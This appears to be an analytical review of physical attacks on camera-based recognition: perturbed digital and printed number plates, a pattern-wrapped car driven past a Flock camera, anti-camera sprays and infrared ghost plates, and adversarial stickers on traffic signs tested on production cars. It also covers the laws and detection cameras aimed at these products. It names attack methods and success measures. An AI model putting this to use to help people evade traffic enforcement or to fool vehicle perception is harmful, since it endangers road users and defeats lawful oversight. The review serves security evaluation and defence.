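Some American drivers have digital number plates, with displays like an e-reader's screen. In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026) used these displays to add small perturbations to a plate. They successfully attacked the long-established plate reader OpenALPR, the commercial reader Plate Recognizer, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that can read text in images. The perturbations covered less than 6.2% of the plate's area, and the tests used physical hardware on a test bed and in real-world conditions.

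The Plate Recognizer result matters most here because it concerns software that a customer might install. It shows that a commercial plate reader can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail as cars drove past. The Qwen3-VL result suggests that replacing a specialised plate reader with a large general model would not by itself remove the weakness.

A driver who has taken control of a digital plate could also display a false number, which is much simpler than using a perturbation. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Digital License Plates* (2024) describes how Josep Rodriguez, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, altered a plate's software so that it could show any characters he liked. The manufacturer, Reviver, had already sold 65,000 plates. A false number misleads people as well as every plate reader, so a perturbation makes sense only for a driver who wants a police officer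 to see the right number and a camera to record the wrong one. Asavisanu and colleagues also found that countermeasures to their attack are practical.

Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos about technology, tried printed patterns on an ordinary plate in 2025. He tested patterns on four systems (according to Coconote's transcript of his video): Rekor, Plate Recognizer, OpenALPR and a reader based on the YOLO detector. He first sorted computer-generated pictures of plates by whether the software missed the plate, misread it or read it correctly. He then printed some of the patterns on clear sheets, put them over a custom plate and drove past a camera at about 12 miles per hour or slower. Some patterns made the software misread the characters, and others made it miss the plate, as Hackaday also reports.

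Jordan says that many of the patterns worked and some did not, but he gives no success rates. He also admits that the low speed made the test easy for the cameras by giving them a good view of the plate. If anything, that makes the cameras' failures more impressive, but without counts nobody can compare them with the plate reader's ordinary errors.

Two of the four systems are commercial software, but the camera was Jordan's own. He modelled it on the daytime camera of a Motorola plate reader for police cars, which he took apart but didn't switch on. The reader also has a night camera, which sends out an infrared flash and takes a very short exposure so that the picture is dark except for the plate. Jordan did not reproduce the night camera or test a Flock camera.

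In the video, Jordan presents invisibility as the aim of a later model, although The Decoder describes the existing patterns as invisible. He jokes that he would tell a police officer the printed marks were mud, and he warns viewers that using them on a public road is probably illegal.

### The wrapped car and the Flock camera

Only one of these projects, noRecognition, put a pattern in front of a commercial camera of the kind used on American streets. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, runs it. *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) describes the clothing he has been developing to confuse person detection and face recognition. His software generates a pattern, tests it on a detector, adjusts it and retests it. By August 2026 he had run about 31 million tests and had patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, according to TechSpot.

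That month, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a test on a car. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. The first reports described a clear success. Bitdefender wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, although Swearingen mentioned that the wheels had been a problem.

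Donut Media's video was less flattering. Carscoops reports that the system identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says a Flock camera does not save a photograph if its confidence is below 75%, so the team needed to get under that figure. When they wrapped only the car's body, the camera still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera stopped triggering only when they also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

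This is a system-level success, but it also shows how much of a pattern's effect can be lost between open models and a product. Swearingen's patterns had beaten every open-source detector he tried, yet the Flock camera still easily detected a car covered in one of them, perhaps partly because its software uses details that the wrap left exposed, such as the wheels and windows.

It is also unclear how much the computed pattern contributed to the final result. Covering a car's windows with any material makes it look less like a car, and Carscoops does not mention a test with plain material over the same areas. Zha and colleagues made this kind of comparison with random light spots, and showed that the effect of their attack depended on computing the spots.

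The number of runs matters too, because these cameras make mistakes without any attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) mentions that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Yaris test, which was about noticing a car rather than reading its plate. But a single missed car is weak evidence that the wrap works unless the same camera reliably detects the same car on repeated passes without it.

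Independent testers have trouble getting the equipment for such a study. IPVM, which tests security cameras, says it repeatedly offered Flock full price for its products over two years and that Flock blocked every purchase. Jordan says Flock's contracts also forbid customers from taking the cameras apart or reverse-engineering them.

Even a successful plate pattern would leave a driver partly identifiable to Flock's system. The cameras also capture a vehicle's make, colour and body type, according to the company's product page, quoted in Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*. A person could also easily spot a Yaris covered in a computed pattern in the footage.

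Kate Rose, a security researcher and clothing designer, tried to spoil the records in plate-reader databases. *This Shirt Hates Surveillance* describes her Adversarial Fashion line of clothes covered with pictures of number plates. Rose used an open-source plate reader to find sizes, shapes and lettering that the software would accept as plates. In this appearing attack, each false plate adds a useless entry to the database. A great many people would have to wear such clothes to make the database much less useful, and the operator could filter out plates that aren't attached to cars.

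### What carries over to speed enforcement

SPAR and RoLMA report the strongest measurements, which are for open-source models whose parameters the attackers had. CIAplates and Jordan's tests cover commercial software, and the Yaris test covers a complete commercial product. None of these tests involved a speed camera, and speed cameras differ from Flock's cameras in ways that affect each attack.

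The Flock camera missed the Yaris because its software decides whether there is a vehicle to photograph. In a speed camera that uses radar or sensors in the road, the measured speed triggers the photograph, so the camera would still photograph a wrapped car, with its plate as clear as before.

A pattern on or around the plate could still make automatic reading fail. But a person could read the plate in the camera's photograph, so the attack's success would depend on what the enforcement agency does with plates the software can't read. Impersonation, where the software confidently reads the plate as a different valid number, could do more harm because the error might go unnoticed.

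Cameras that measure average speed are more vulnerable, because they need matching reads at both ends of a stretch of road. Suppose the software normally reads 90% of plates correctly, and a printed rim halves this to 45%. If errors at the two cameras are independent, both read the plate correctly for 81% of cars without the rim (0.9²) and about 20% with it (0.45²). A pattern that caused the same misreading at both cameras would help the driver less, because the software would still find a match and calculate a speed, though for the wrong number.

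The assumed halving is close to SPAR's average, which includes sunlight, dusk and street lighting. A camera that lights plates with an infrared lamp would take pictures more like Kalidasu and Ganapathy's flash photographs, in which the disruption rim increased the number of correct reads.

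## Do clear sprays and reflective films blind enforcement cameras?

Drivers who want to hide a number plate from cameras have simpler options than a computed pattern. For about 20 years they have been able to buy clear sprays that supposedly make a plate unreadable in flash photographs. In *News Reports Show Red-light and Speed Cameras Issue Tickets Unfairly*, PhantomPlate compared the effect of its PhotoBlocker spray to taking a flash photograph of a mirror. The plate would look ordinary to a person, but the reflected flash would wash out the characters in the camera's picture.

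Other sellers offer ghost plates, which people can read but cameras supposedly can't, or transparent films that turn an ordinary plate into one. These mostly target infrared cameras, which record light just outside the range of human vision.

Clear sprays and reflective films act on the light that reaches the camera's sensor, before any model processes the picture. They are not adversarial perturbations, because nobody computes them to mislead a particular model. If they make the characters disappear from the picture, no plate reader can recover them, however robust its model is.

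### Where the flash goes

*Implications of the Method of Construction of UK Number Plates* (Rhead, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UK Home Office, distinguishes three kinds of reflection. A mirror reflects light at the same angle it arrived, but on the opposite side. A matt surface scatters light in all directions. A retroreflective surface returns most of it towards the source. Britain introduced retroreflective number plates at the end of 1972. Their sheeting contains tiny glass spheres or pyramid-shaped structures that turn the light around. It spreads the returning light slightly, so that some reaches the driver's eyes rather than all returning to the headlamps. A camera next to its own lamp receives some of the returning light in the same way.

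A smooth, clear coat of lacquer over this sheeting reflects only about 4% of the light that strikes it nearly head-on. Most of the rest passes through to the sheeting, which returns it as usual.

The glossy coat also tends to reflect the flash away from the camera, because enforcement cameras usually photograph cars from the side of the road or from above. Suppose a camera and its flash are 20 metres from a plate, at an angle of 20 degrees to the direction the plate faces. The reflection leaves at 20 degrees to the other side, so after 20 metres it is about 14 metres from the camera. The reflection would dazzle the camera only if the plate faced it almost exactly.

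Even a reflection that reaches the lens may not hide the number. A plate reader needs contrast between the characters and their background, and a coating over the whole plate adds similar glare to both. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on an image whose brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Glare added to the plate | Background | Characters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 | 160 |
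| 60 | 240 | 80 | 160 |
| 150 | 255 (maximum) | 170 | 85 |
| 235 or more | 255 (maximum) | 255 (maximum) | 0 |

With glare of 60, the plate looks brighter but is just as easy to read. The background reaches its maximum brightness at 75, and further glare shrinks the difference between it and the characters. The characters vanish at 235, when the weak mirror sends the camera more light than the retroreflective background does. A real camera would lose them at somewhat lower glare, because noise and light scattered inside the lens can hide small differences. But an overexposed background alone does not make a plate unreadable, as Kalidasu and Ganapathy's flash photographs of very bright but readable plates show.

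Some cameras have no visible flash to reflect. *Red Light Camera Countermeasures Don't Always Work* cites red-light cameras in several Georgia towns that took infrared pictures day and night.

### The spray tests

The Los Angeles police ran the most informative test, on red-light cameras that used both video and flash photography. The Institute of Transportation Engineers published the results in its journal in 2010, and The Truth About Cars' *LAPD Test Finds License Plate Covers, Sprays Ineffective* quotes them at length. The police treated three patrol cars, using PhotoBlocker, a generic lacquer spray and a convex plastic cover also meant to reflect the flash, and left a fourth untreated as a control. They closed an intersection, set its lights to red and drove the cars through a total of 160 times, by day and night, in both directions.

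Every rear plate was clearly legible at night, when the flash supplies most of the light and the sprays should have worked best. The treated cars did not differ significantly from the control, and the police could have issued a citation every time. If anything, the plastic cover occasionally made the front plate slightly easier to read.

Legibility fell notably only between 8 and 9 in the morning, when the sun was low, and only for cars heading west, whose rear plates faced the sun. For these cars, the branded spray reduced legibility in 10% of cases and the generic one in 20%, while the cover made half the images unreadable. Cars heading east produced good images with or without treatment. The flash had not caused similar losses because it sits beside the camera, so a mirror-like reflection usually misses the lens. Sunlight comes from a different direction, and at certain angles a glossy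 surface reflects it straight into the camera.

Averaged over all conditions, each spray lowered the image-quality score by about 5%, while the cover raised it by about 5% despite very poor results in low sun. A driver with a shiny plate might therefore escape a fine on a particular road on a bright morning but would have no protection there in the evening.

The test was too small to measure these morning losses precisely. If the police divided the 160 runs evenly, each car made about ten westbound runs in daylight, so a single photograph could account for the difference between 10% and 20%. The night result is more reliable because it covers every run in the dark and includes a control. The police had an interest in showing that their cameras worked, but they also published the conditions in which the cameras did badly.

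A group of radar-detector reviewers reached the same conclusion using a borrowed photo radar unit and a replica of a red-light camera. They sprayed PhotoBlocker on plates from California, Michigan and Colorado. The highly reflective California plate looked slightly brighter in the photographs but stayed legible, and the other two looked the same as untreated plates. An ordinary gloss spray from a hardware store gave identical results. The reviewers could produce a washed-out picture like those in the sellers' videos only when the camera was very close, level with the plate and set to overexpose heavily. They could not do it from more than 80 feet away, a typical distance for a red-light camera.

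Two other episodes often appear alongside these tests but provide less evidence about sprays. The television programme *MythBusters* tried several mail-order plate covers in March 2007, and all of them failed, according to Autoblog's *Mythbusters fail to foil the speedcamera* (2007). In June 2008, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Tom Corbett, reached a settlement with Innovative Media, which sold PhotoBlocker and several covers online. According to Daily Insurer's *Pennsylvania AG Notes Settlement in License Plate Case* (2008), the company had to stop doing business in the state, disclose that its products were illegal to use there, and pay $25,000. Corbett called its claims about effectiveness "questionable" and its statements about tests by police and news agencies confusing. He was enforcing consumer law, though, and the settlement contains no test of the spray.

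Some drivers still spray reflective paint on their plates to try to defeat cameras. In August 2026 Motor1 described a video with nearly 2 million views about one such paint. The manufacturer sells the paint to make things like mailboxes and bicycles easier to see at night, and Motor1 found no clear evidence that it works against cameras.

### Why infrared is different

Many plate readers light the plate with an infrared lamp, which lets them work at night without dazzling drivers. Infrared lighting gives evaders an opportunity that a glossy spray doesn't, because a material can look like an ordinary plate to a person but quite different to an infrared camera.

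Overexposure is one of several ways a plate can lose contrast in an infrared image. Popular accounts describe the effect as another kind of dazzle. Auto Express, for example, describes a film that blinds the camera by reflecting its infrared light. But a plate can also lose contrast when its background darkens. Suppose the plate in the earlier example still has a background of 180 and characters of 20 in visible light, but an altered material changes the infrared values to 35 and 20. The difference falls from 160 to 15, and the infrared camera records an almost uniformly dark plate. The plate would be similarly hard to read if the characters became nearly as bright as the background.

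A glossy spray fails because it leaves the reflection from the plate's sheeting intact and sends its own reflection away from the camera. A ghost plate can succeed without depending on the sun's angle, because it changes the light that returns to the camera in the only part of the spectrum the camera records.

Success still depends on the camera and the surrounding light. Motor1 reports that a seller of anti-camera film admitted to the broadcaster CBS that a camera's infrared flash might be too weak for the film to obscure the plate's characters completely. Headlights, streetlights and sunlight could also reduce the effect. One driver in Queens, New York, paid $56 for two of the company's stickers and got a ticket after the police found the film on his plate.

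Ordinary plates also differ in infrared. Gurney, Rhead and colleagues, in *The Effect of Retro-reflectivity and Reflectance of UK Number Plates*, found that a plate's infrared performance can differ significantly from its performance in visible light. Rhead and colleagues measured 20 white front plates and found that reflectance varied by up to 30%. Plates with a thick plastic front and plates with a thin film behaved similarly in visible light but differently in the near infrared. Brightness and contrast varied even across 250 pictures that Rhead and colleagues examined from a single camera, all taken in one lane within 15 minutes.

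A camera therefore has to tolerate a wide range of legal plates, which should also help it read some altered ones. The British standard now includes a minimum contrast in the near infrared. *Near Infrared (NIR) test*, a guide from the British Number Plate Manufacturers Association (BNMA), explains that testers use the characters B and 8, which are easy to confuse, and fail a plate if the contrast is too low. The test applies to the plate as manufactured, so it can't detect a film the owner adds later.

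### How often do plates defeat the cameras?

A good test of ghost plates would repeat the Los Angeles test, with the same cars driven past the same cameras by day and by night, with and without altered plates. The published British figures were counted in other ways.

In October 2023 Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned in his *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* that even with 97% accuracy, a network making about 80 million reads a day would produce up to 2.4 million inaccurate ones. That 3% error rate combines altered plates with every other cause of error. Cameras can also miss plates because of poor installation. In earlier field trials, Rhead and colleagues found that incorrectly installed cameras had capture rates of only 5% to 60%, with worse results on dark October evenings than on bright June ones.

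The closest figure to a system-level failure rate comes from London. Regtransfers' *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"* quotes a parliamentary inquiry's finding that authorities there reject about 13,000 traffic offences a month, or 10–15% of the total, because the number plates are unreadable. The drivers in these cases go unpunished, which is the purpose of a ghost plate. But dirt, damage and badly adjusted cameras can also make a plate unreadable, and the figure does not separate these causes from deliberate alteration.

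### The origin of "one in 15"

In *Ghosts on the road* (December 2025), the same inquiry warned that as many as one in 15 vehicles may carry modified, non-compliant plates. The report came from the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, an informal group of British parliamentarians. Newspapers repeated the figure widely, but it appears to come from a single small count that was already more than two years old.

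Chapman (2023), in *Mr Loophole issues urgent warning over ‘foolish’ number plate offence*, describes that count. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner, reported on a study that used a plate-reading camera on a dual carriageway near Gatwick Airport. Of 683 plates, 41 had some kind of anti-camera technology, which is 6%, or about one in 17. Chapman's article rounded this up to one in 15 and applied it to the whole country. Highways News' *"Two million" doctoring number plates to avoid ULEZ* bases its estimate of "two million" drivers on the same report by Porter.

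Sampson's letter then cited one in 15 as "one recent estimate". Auto Express later presented the Gatwick count and Sampson's figure as separate estimates, but Sampson had not done his own count and was probably referring to Porter's.

Even if the 683 vehicles were a random sample, chance would leave a range of roughly 4% to 8%. The larger problem is that traffic on one road near an airport may not be typical of Britain. The road may carry unusually many taxis, and the inquiry heard evidence that taxi drivers alter their plates to avoid airport drop-off fees and other charges.

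The meaning of the figure also changed as people repeated it. Porter counted plates with "ANPR-defeating material". The parliamentary group's summary refers to modified, non-compliant plates. *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'* (Lancefield, 2025) describes plates "designed to evade" the cameras. In the passage that Regtransfers quotes, one in 15 plates "may be illegible to ANPR cameras".

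These descriptions cover different sets of plates. A plate can remain fully readable even when its owner has applied a product bought to defeat cameras, as the sprayed plates in Los Angeles did. Cameras can also read some plates that break the rules on lettering or spacing, while mud can make a legal plate illegible. Counting suspicious materials doesn't show how many plates cameras fail to read, so the one-in-15 figure can't be used as an attack success rate.

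The figures for London taxis have a similar problem. Road Safety GB's *"Explosive" report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025) reports that Transport for London used special cameras during 1,000 vehicle checks and found that 41% of licensed taxis had non-compliant plates. The headline of TaxiPoint's *GHOST TAXIS EXPOSED* changed this to four in ten taxis and private hire vehicles "caught using stealth plates". Later checks of around 800 vehicles found a rate of 38%, and Road Safety GB takes the drop as a sign that enforcement had helped. Even if both groups were random samples, a drop of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

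The motoring organisation RAC, the Motor Insurers' Bureau and the manufacturers' association that published the infrared guide funded the inquiry. The manufacturers could gain from one of its main recommendations, to restrict the number of licensed sellers, but that doesn't make the recommendation wrong. There are 34,455 registered suppliers, many working from private homes, and the case for tighter control does not depend on whether one in 15 plates is altered or one in 50.

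### A second picture in different light

If a reflected flash spoils one photograph, a video frame from just before or after the flash may still show the plate number. A second infrared picture helps much less with a ghost plate, because the altered material affects both pictures in the same way. Reading a ghost plate requires a picture in visible light, where the plate looks normal.

A person, or the plate reader itself, can sometimes recover the number from a colour picture. The picture can also expose the alteration, because a ghost plate is legible in colour but faint or blank in infrared, while mud hides a plate in both. *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* (Richman, 2026) describes a camera from the British company MAV Systems that uses AI to analyse both kinds of image. In trials, some of which had run for nearly two years by September 2026, police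 detected between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day in some busy areas.

West Midlands Police had similar results in a pilot of an AI camera. According to Highways News' *West Midlands Police trial AI camera in ghost plate crackdown*, the camera recorded 4,335 instances of ghost plates on 2,961 vehicles in the first two weeks, and traditional cameras would probably have missed these vehicles.

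These counts show that police can find large numbers of suspicious plates automatically, and they are the best evidence that ghost plates are real. But nobody can calculate a national rate from them without the total number of passing vehicles. Richman treats the long trials as a sign that the system works, yet neither account gives the number of flagged plates that turned out to be legal. False alarms are a real possibility because ordinary plates vary so much in infrared, so someone should examine a flagged plate before its owner is fined.

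A colour camera also needs streetlights, headlights or a visible flash to show the plate at night, when the infrared lamp is most useful. A system that relies on infrared alone after dark is still vulnerable to the trick.

In September 2026 the British government announced funding for a new National Roads Policing Coordination Centre, which will help police forces in England share intelligence and technology. The Department for Transport's announcement, *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*, also included a trial of goggles that can detect plates altered to be unreadable by cameras. The department did not explain how the goggles work, but they presumably show an officer roughly what an infrared camera would record.

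Police have not always needed such equipment to spot a modified plate. A Metropolitan Police officer told a tribunal that drivers could modify a plate to reduce the chance of detection, and The Register (2012) added that officers who inspect such a vehicle can normally tell. However, modifications are much easier to spot on a parked car than on a passing one, and Richman points out that ghost plates look legal to passing officers. Goggles could help officers spot these plates in passing traffic, but they can't identify a speeding driver whose plate an unattended camera has already failed to read.

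### Laws against obscuring a plate

Using one of these products can be illegal even if it barely works. All 50 US states require plates to be visible and legible, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. These laws are hard to apply to a ghost plate, because a police officer can read it easily. Some states have therefore extended their rules to cover reading by machines. Motor1 reports that California prohibits any product that impairs the reading of a plate by an electronic device operated by police or a toll facility. Pennsylvania's vehicle code prohibits products that obscure a plate from automated red-light cameras, and Corbett relied on this when he called the sprays and covers illegal to use.

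Florida's law, in force since 1 October 2025, covers sprays, coatings, reflective materials and any other substance or covering that interferes with a plate's legibility, its visibility from an angle or its "detectability". It made using ghost plates, previously a non-criminal traffic infraction, a more serious offence. Under this wording, a driver whose spray didn't work might argue that it hadn't interfered with the plate, though that defence would be awkward if they had bought the spray to avoid fines.

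In Britain, drivers who display a plate incorrectly face a fine of up to £1,000. The parliamentary group wants a higher fine, penalty points and the seizure of repeat offenders' vehicles. The government has also consulted on stronger penalties, and the committee responsible for the British plate standard has proposed changes to the plates. In UK Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2026), a written answer from January, a transport minister said the changes would require every finished plate to be flat, end the production of raised characters and make plates with "ghost" characteristics harder to get. Drivers could still add a film to a compliant plate after buying it.

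## Do altered traffic signs fool the cars on sale today?

Most researchers who alter traffic signs test them on models that anyone can download. Cars on sale use models that these researchers cannot inspect, along with other software that decides which signs to show the driver and when. The first teams to test their patterns on production cars each tried only one make.

### Early tests on single makes

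In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first successful attack on a real car. They altered speed-limit signs using an extended version of the method from *DARTS*, and at first expected fewer than 5% to fool the car, because they didn't know its sign-recognition model. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the original sign. They picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

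About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% is a fair estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve, but not of how often a computed sign works, because the researchers had already discarded most of their candidates. They counted a success when the car reported the wrong limit they had chosen, or when its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They counted a failure when the car reported nothing, since ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response, although researchers who study hiding attacks count that outcome as a success.

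In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that its researchers had made a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Both cars had cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers first used stickers computed to fool their own classifier, then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. One strip of black tape, about 2 inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was still enough to make the camera read 85, and one cruise-control mode began to speed the car up.

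The strip of tape is hardly an adversarial perturbation, because it makes a 3 look more like an 8, a trick anyone could think of without using a model. McAfee's researchers could not fool a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, though they tested it only briefly. According to Fortune (2020), the company did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports two attacks on an unnamed 2021 car that could recognise only speed-limit signs. One pattern was meant to hide a 40 km/h sign and the other to make the car misread it. In both cases the car passed the sign without displaying 40. The researchers had generated the patterns using the detector YOLO v5. In a separate driving test with their own camera, the hiding pattern worked on that detector in 96.5% of frames. The researchers tried each attack on the production car only once, according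 to Wang and colleagues, who checked with them.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out whether such attacks work on cars in general. They did not identify the cars, under an agreement with the manufacturers, but the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the researchers had five functions to attack.

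Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. The first was the 2018 detector version of RP2, the method behind the well-known stop-sign stickers. The second was SIB, from 2019, and the third came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. In comparable tests, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, and SIB did better, at 84.5% against 60.5%. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

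The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove each car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, and repeated each combination three times. They judged the result by what the car displayed when a driver would need the sign. A hiding attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before reaching it. The cars showed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, so a hiding attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear then. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on time in every run.

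The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it worked all three times, hiding the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
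| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The published success rates were too high for real cars and ranked the attacks in the wrong order. The attack with the highest published rate never worked, while one pattern from the attack with the lowest rate worked every time on one car.

The 6.67% figure averages very different results, so it does not describe the risk to any particular car. The rate was zero for four of the five functions. For the fifth, two of the six patterns worked in every run, and an attacker who owned that model of car could find them in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues note that this car's stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable to these two patterns than research models had been, but they could not tell why.

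### How far the results extend

Three runs can miss an attack that works only some of the time. An attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Some of the 28 failures could therefore be attacks that work occasionally, though it's unlikely that many are, since none of those 84 runs succeeded. More runs would have been hard to compare, because testing a single car already took over two hours and the daylight would have changed during a longer test.

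Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because they added up the sales of all five possible brands although they tested only four, and they assumed that every car from a brand recognizes signs as the tested model does. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the same calculation would give about 19%.

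A stored map could defeat a hiding attack by supplying the limit when the camera misses the sign. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) included a company statement, made after McAfee's test, that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against other data such as crowd-sourced maps. But maps cannot explain why attacks failed in the four-car test, because no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source except the camera.

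The test covered only hiding attacks, in bright sun, on two types of sign. Its results do not contradict those of McAfee or Morgulis and colleagues, who tried to make a car read the wrong number.

### Cars that store a sign until they pass it

Wang and colleagues suggest that the hiding attacks did badly partly because of how cars store detections. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited up to a minute. They then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared as the car passed it.

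These cars stored the sign and its location until they reached it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

Suppose that the car has n chances on its approach, each just long enough to detect a sign and store it. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them. If it works with probability p each time, and the chances are independent, then:

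P(sign stays hidden) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An appearing attack needs only one success. If it works with probability q each time, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

On a car that stores signs, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten chances succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, because it must work every time. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, because it needs to work only once. The hiding attack is therefore less likely to succeed on such a car, even though its success rate in a frame-by-frame test is nine times higher.

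A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign. If the car can first detect the sign at distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a detection, it has n = d / (v × t) chances. With a distance of 30 metres and a storage time of one second, that is about two chances at 30 mph and about 13 at 5 mph. The slow approach in the car park therefore gave the cars many more chances than they would have on a road, and probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

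### Where independence fails

Successive video frames show the same pattern to the same model in nearly the same light, so a pattern that hides a sign at 20 metres will probably also hide it at 19. If all ten chances always turned out the same way, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the appearing attack 10% of the time instead of 65%. A car's real approach to a sign probably falls between these two cases.

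For example, the two successful patterns in the four-car test worked on a car that stores signs, at a speed that gave it about 13 chances per approach. If those chances were independent and p = 0.9, an attack would succeed on one such approach about 25% of the time and on three in a row less than 2% of the time. But each pattern succeeded on all three approaches, so it must have worked almost without interruption.

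The probability of success also changes with distance. A hiding attack can't succeed over the whole approach more often than it does at the distance where it is least likely to work, whether or not results at different distances are correlated. An attacker should therefore care more about that distance than about the average.

Storage can't fully explain the low success rate, either. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six patterns tried on it, and the only car that any pattern fooled did store signs. Many of the patterns probably failed because they did not transfer to the cars' models.

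The formulas also leave out attacks that make a car misread a sign, such as McAfee's tape. Wang and colleagues point out that the result of these attacks depends on whether a later reading replaces a stored one. If it does, a speed-limit attack needs to work only in the last stretch before the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range, where a small strip of tape covers very few pixels.

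### Measuring the older attacks again

Few laboratories can afford to test several cars, so Wang and colleagues turned the argument into a measure that needs only an ordinary detector and a printed sign. They divide the approach into k distance bands and record f₁ to f_k, the share of frames in each band in which the attack hides the sign. Each band contains n/k chances, which gives:

System-level hiding success = f₁^(n/k) × f₂^(n/k) × … × f_k^(n/k)

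For appearing attacks, the researchers multiplied the failure rates in the same way and subtracted the product from 1. They then reprinted the older stop-sign attacks and tested them outdoors, at distances from 30 metres down to the sign itself, on the model each attack was designed for and on six others.

| Hiding attack | Own model, average of frames | Own model, system-level estimate | Six other models, average of frames | Six other models, system-level estimate |
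|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, two of the three attacks almost stopped working in their worst bands, where they dropped to 10% and 3%. The third, SIB, never fell below 57% in any band.

These estimates depend heavily on the car's speed and on the storage time, which Wang and colleagues know only to be one second or less. They averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, but only about 2% if it needs half a second. With a storage time of one second, SIB's results on its own model imply a success rate of about 70% at 30 mph and about 12% at 5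 mph.

Wang and colleagues see the estimates for the six other models, which average 12.6%, as consistent with the 6.67% they measured on real cars. This agreement only loosely supports the theory, because the estimates assume road speeds and the real cars were moving at 5 mph.

The comparison between hiding and appearing attacks is more robust because it applies the same assumptions to both. SIB includes an attack of each kind. Counted by frames, the hiding attack did better by a factor of about three on its own model. The appearing attack did better in the system-level estimates, with 87.6% against 45.1% for hiding on the attack's own model and 64.2% against 12.4% on the other six.

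Some technical improvements also matter less under the new measure. One design, proposed in SIB, nests one pattern inside another so that the inner one works at short range and the outer one at long range. When Wang and colleagues added this design to an appearing version of RP2, the attack's average success over frames rose by 22%, but the system-level estimate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already succeeded at some point on nearly every approach.

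### Sign attacks published since 2025

Researchers report high success rates for several newer attacks that they did not test on a production car's complete system. Ji and colleagues moved the pattern to the rim of the sign, where it leaves the number or symbol uncovered and drivers are less likely to notice it. They report success rates of up to 90% on open recognition models and also photographed printed samples outdoors.

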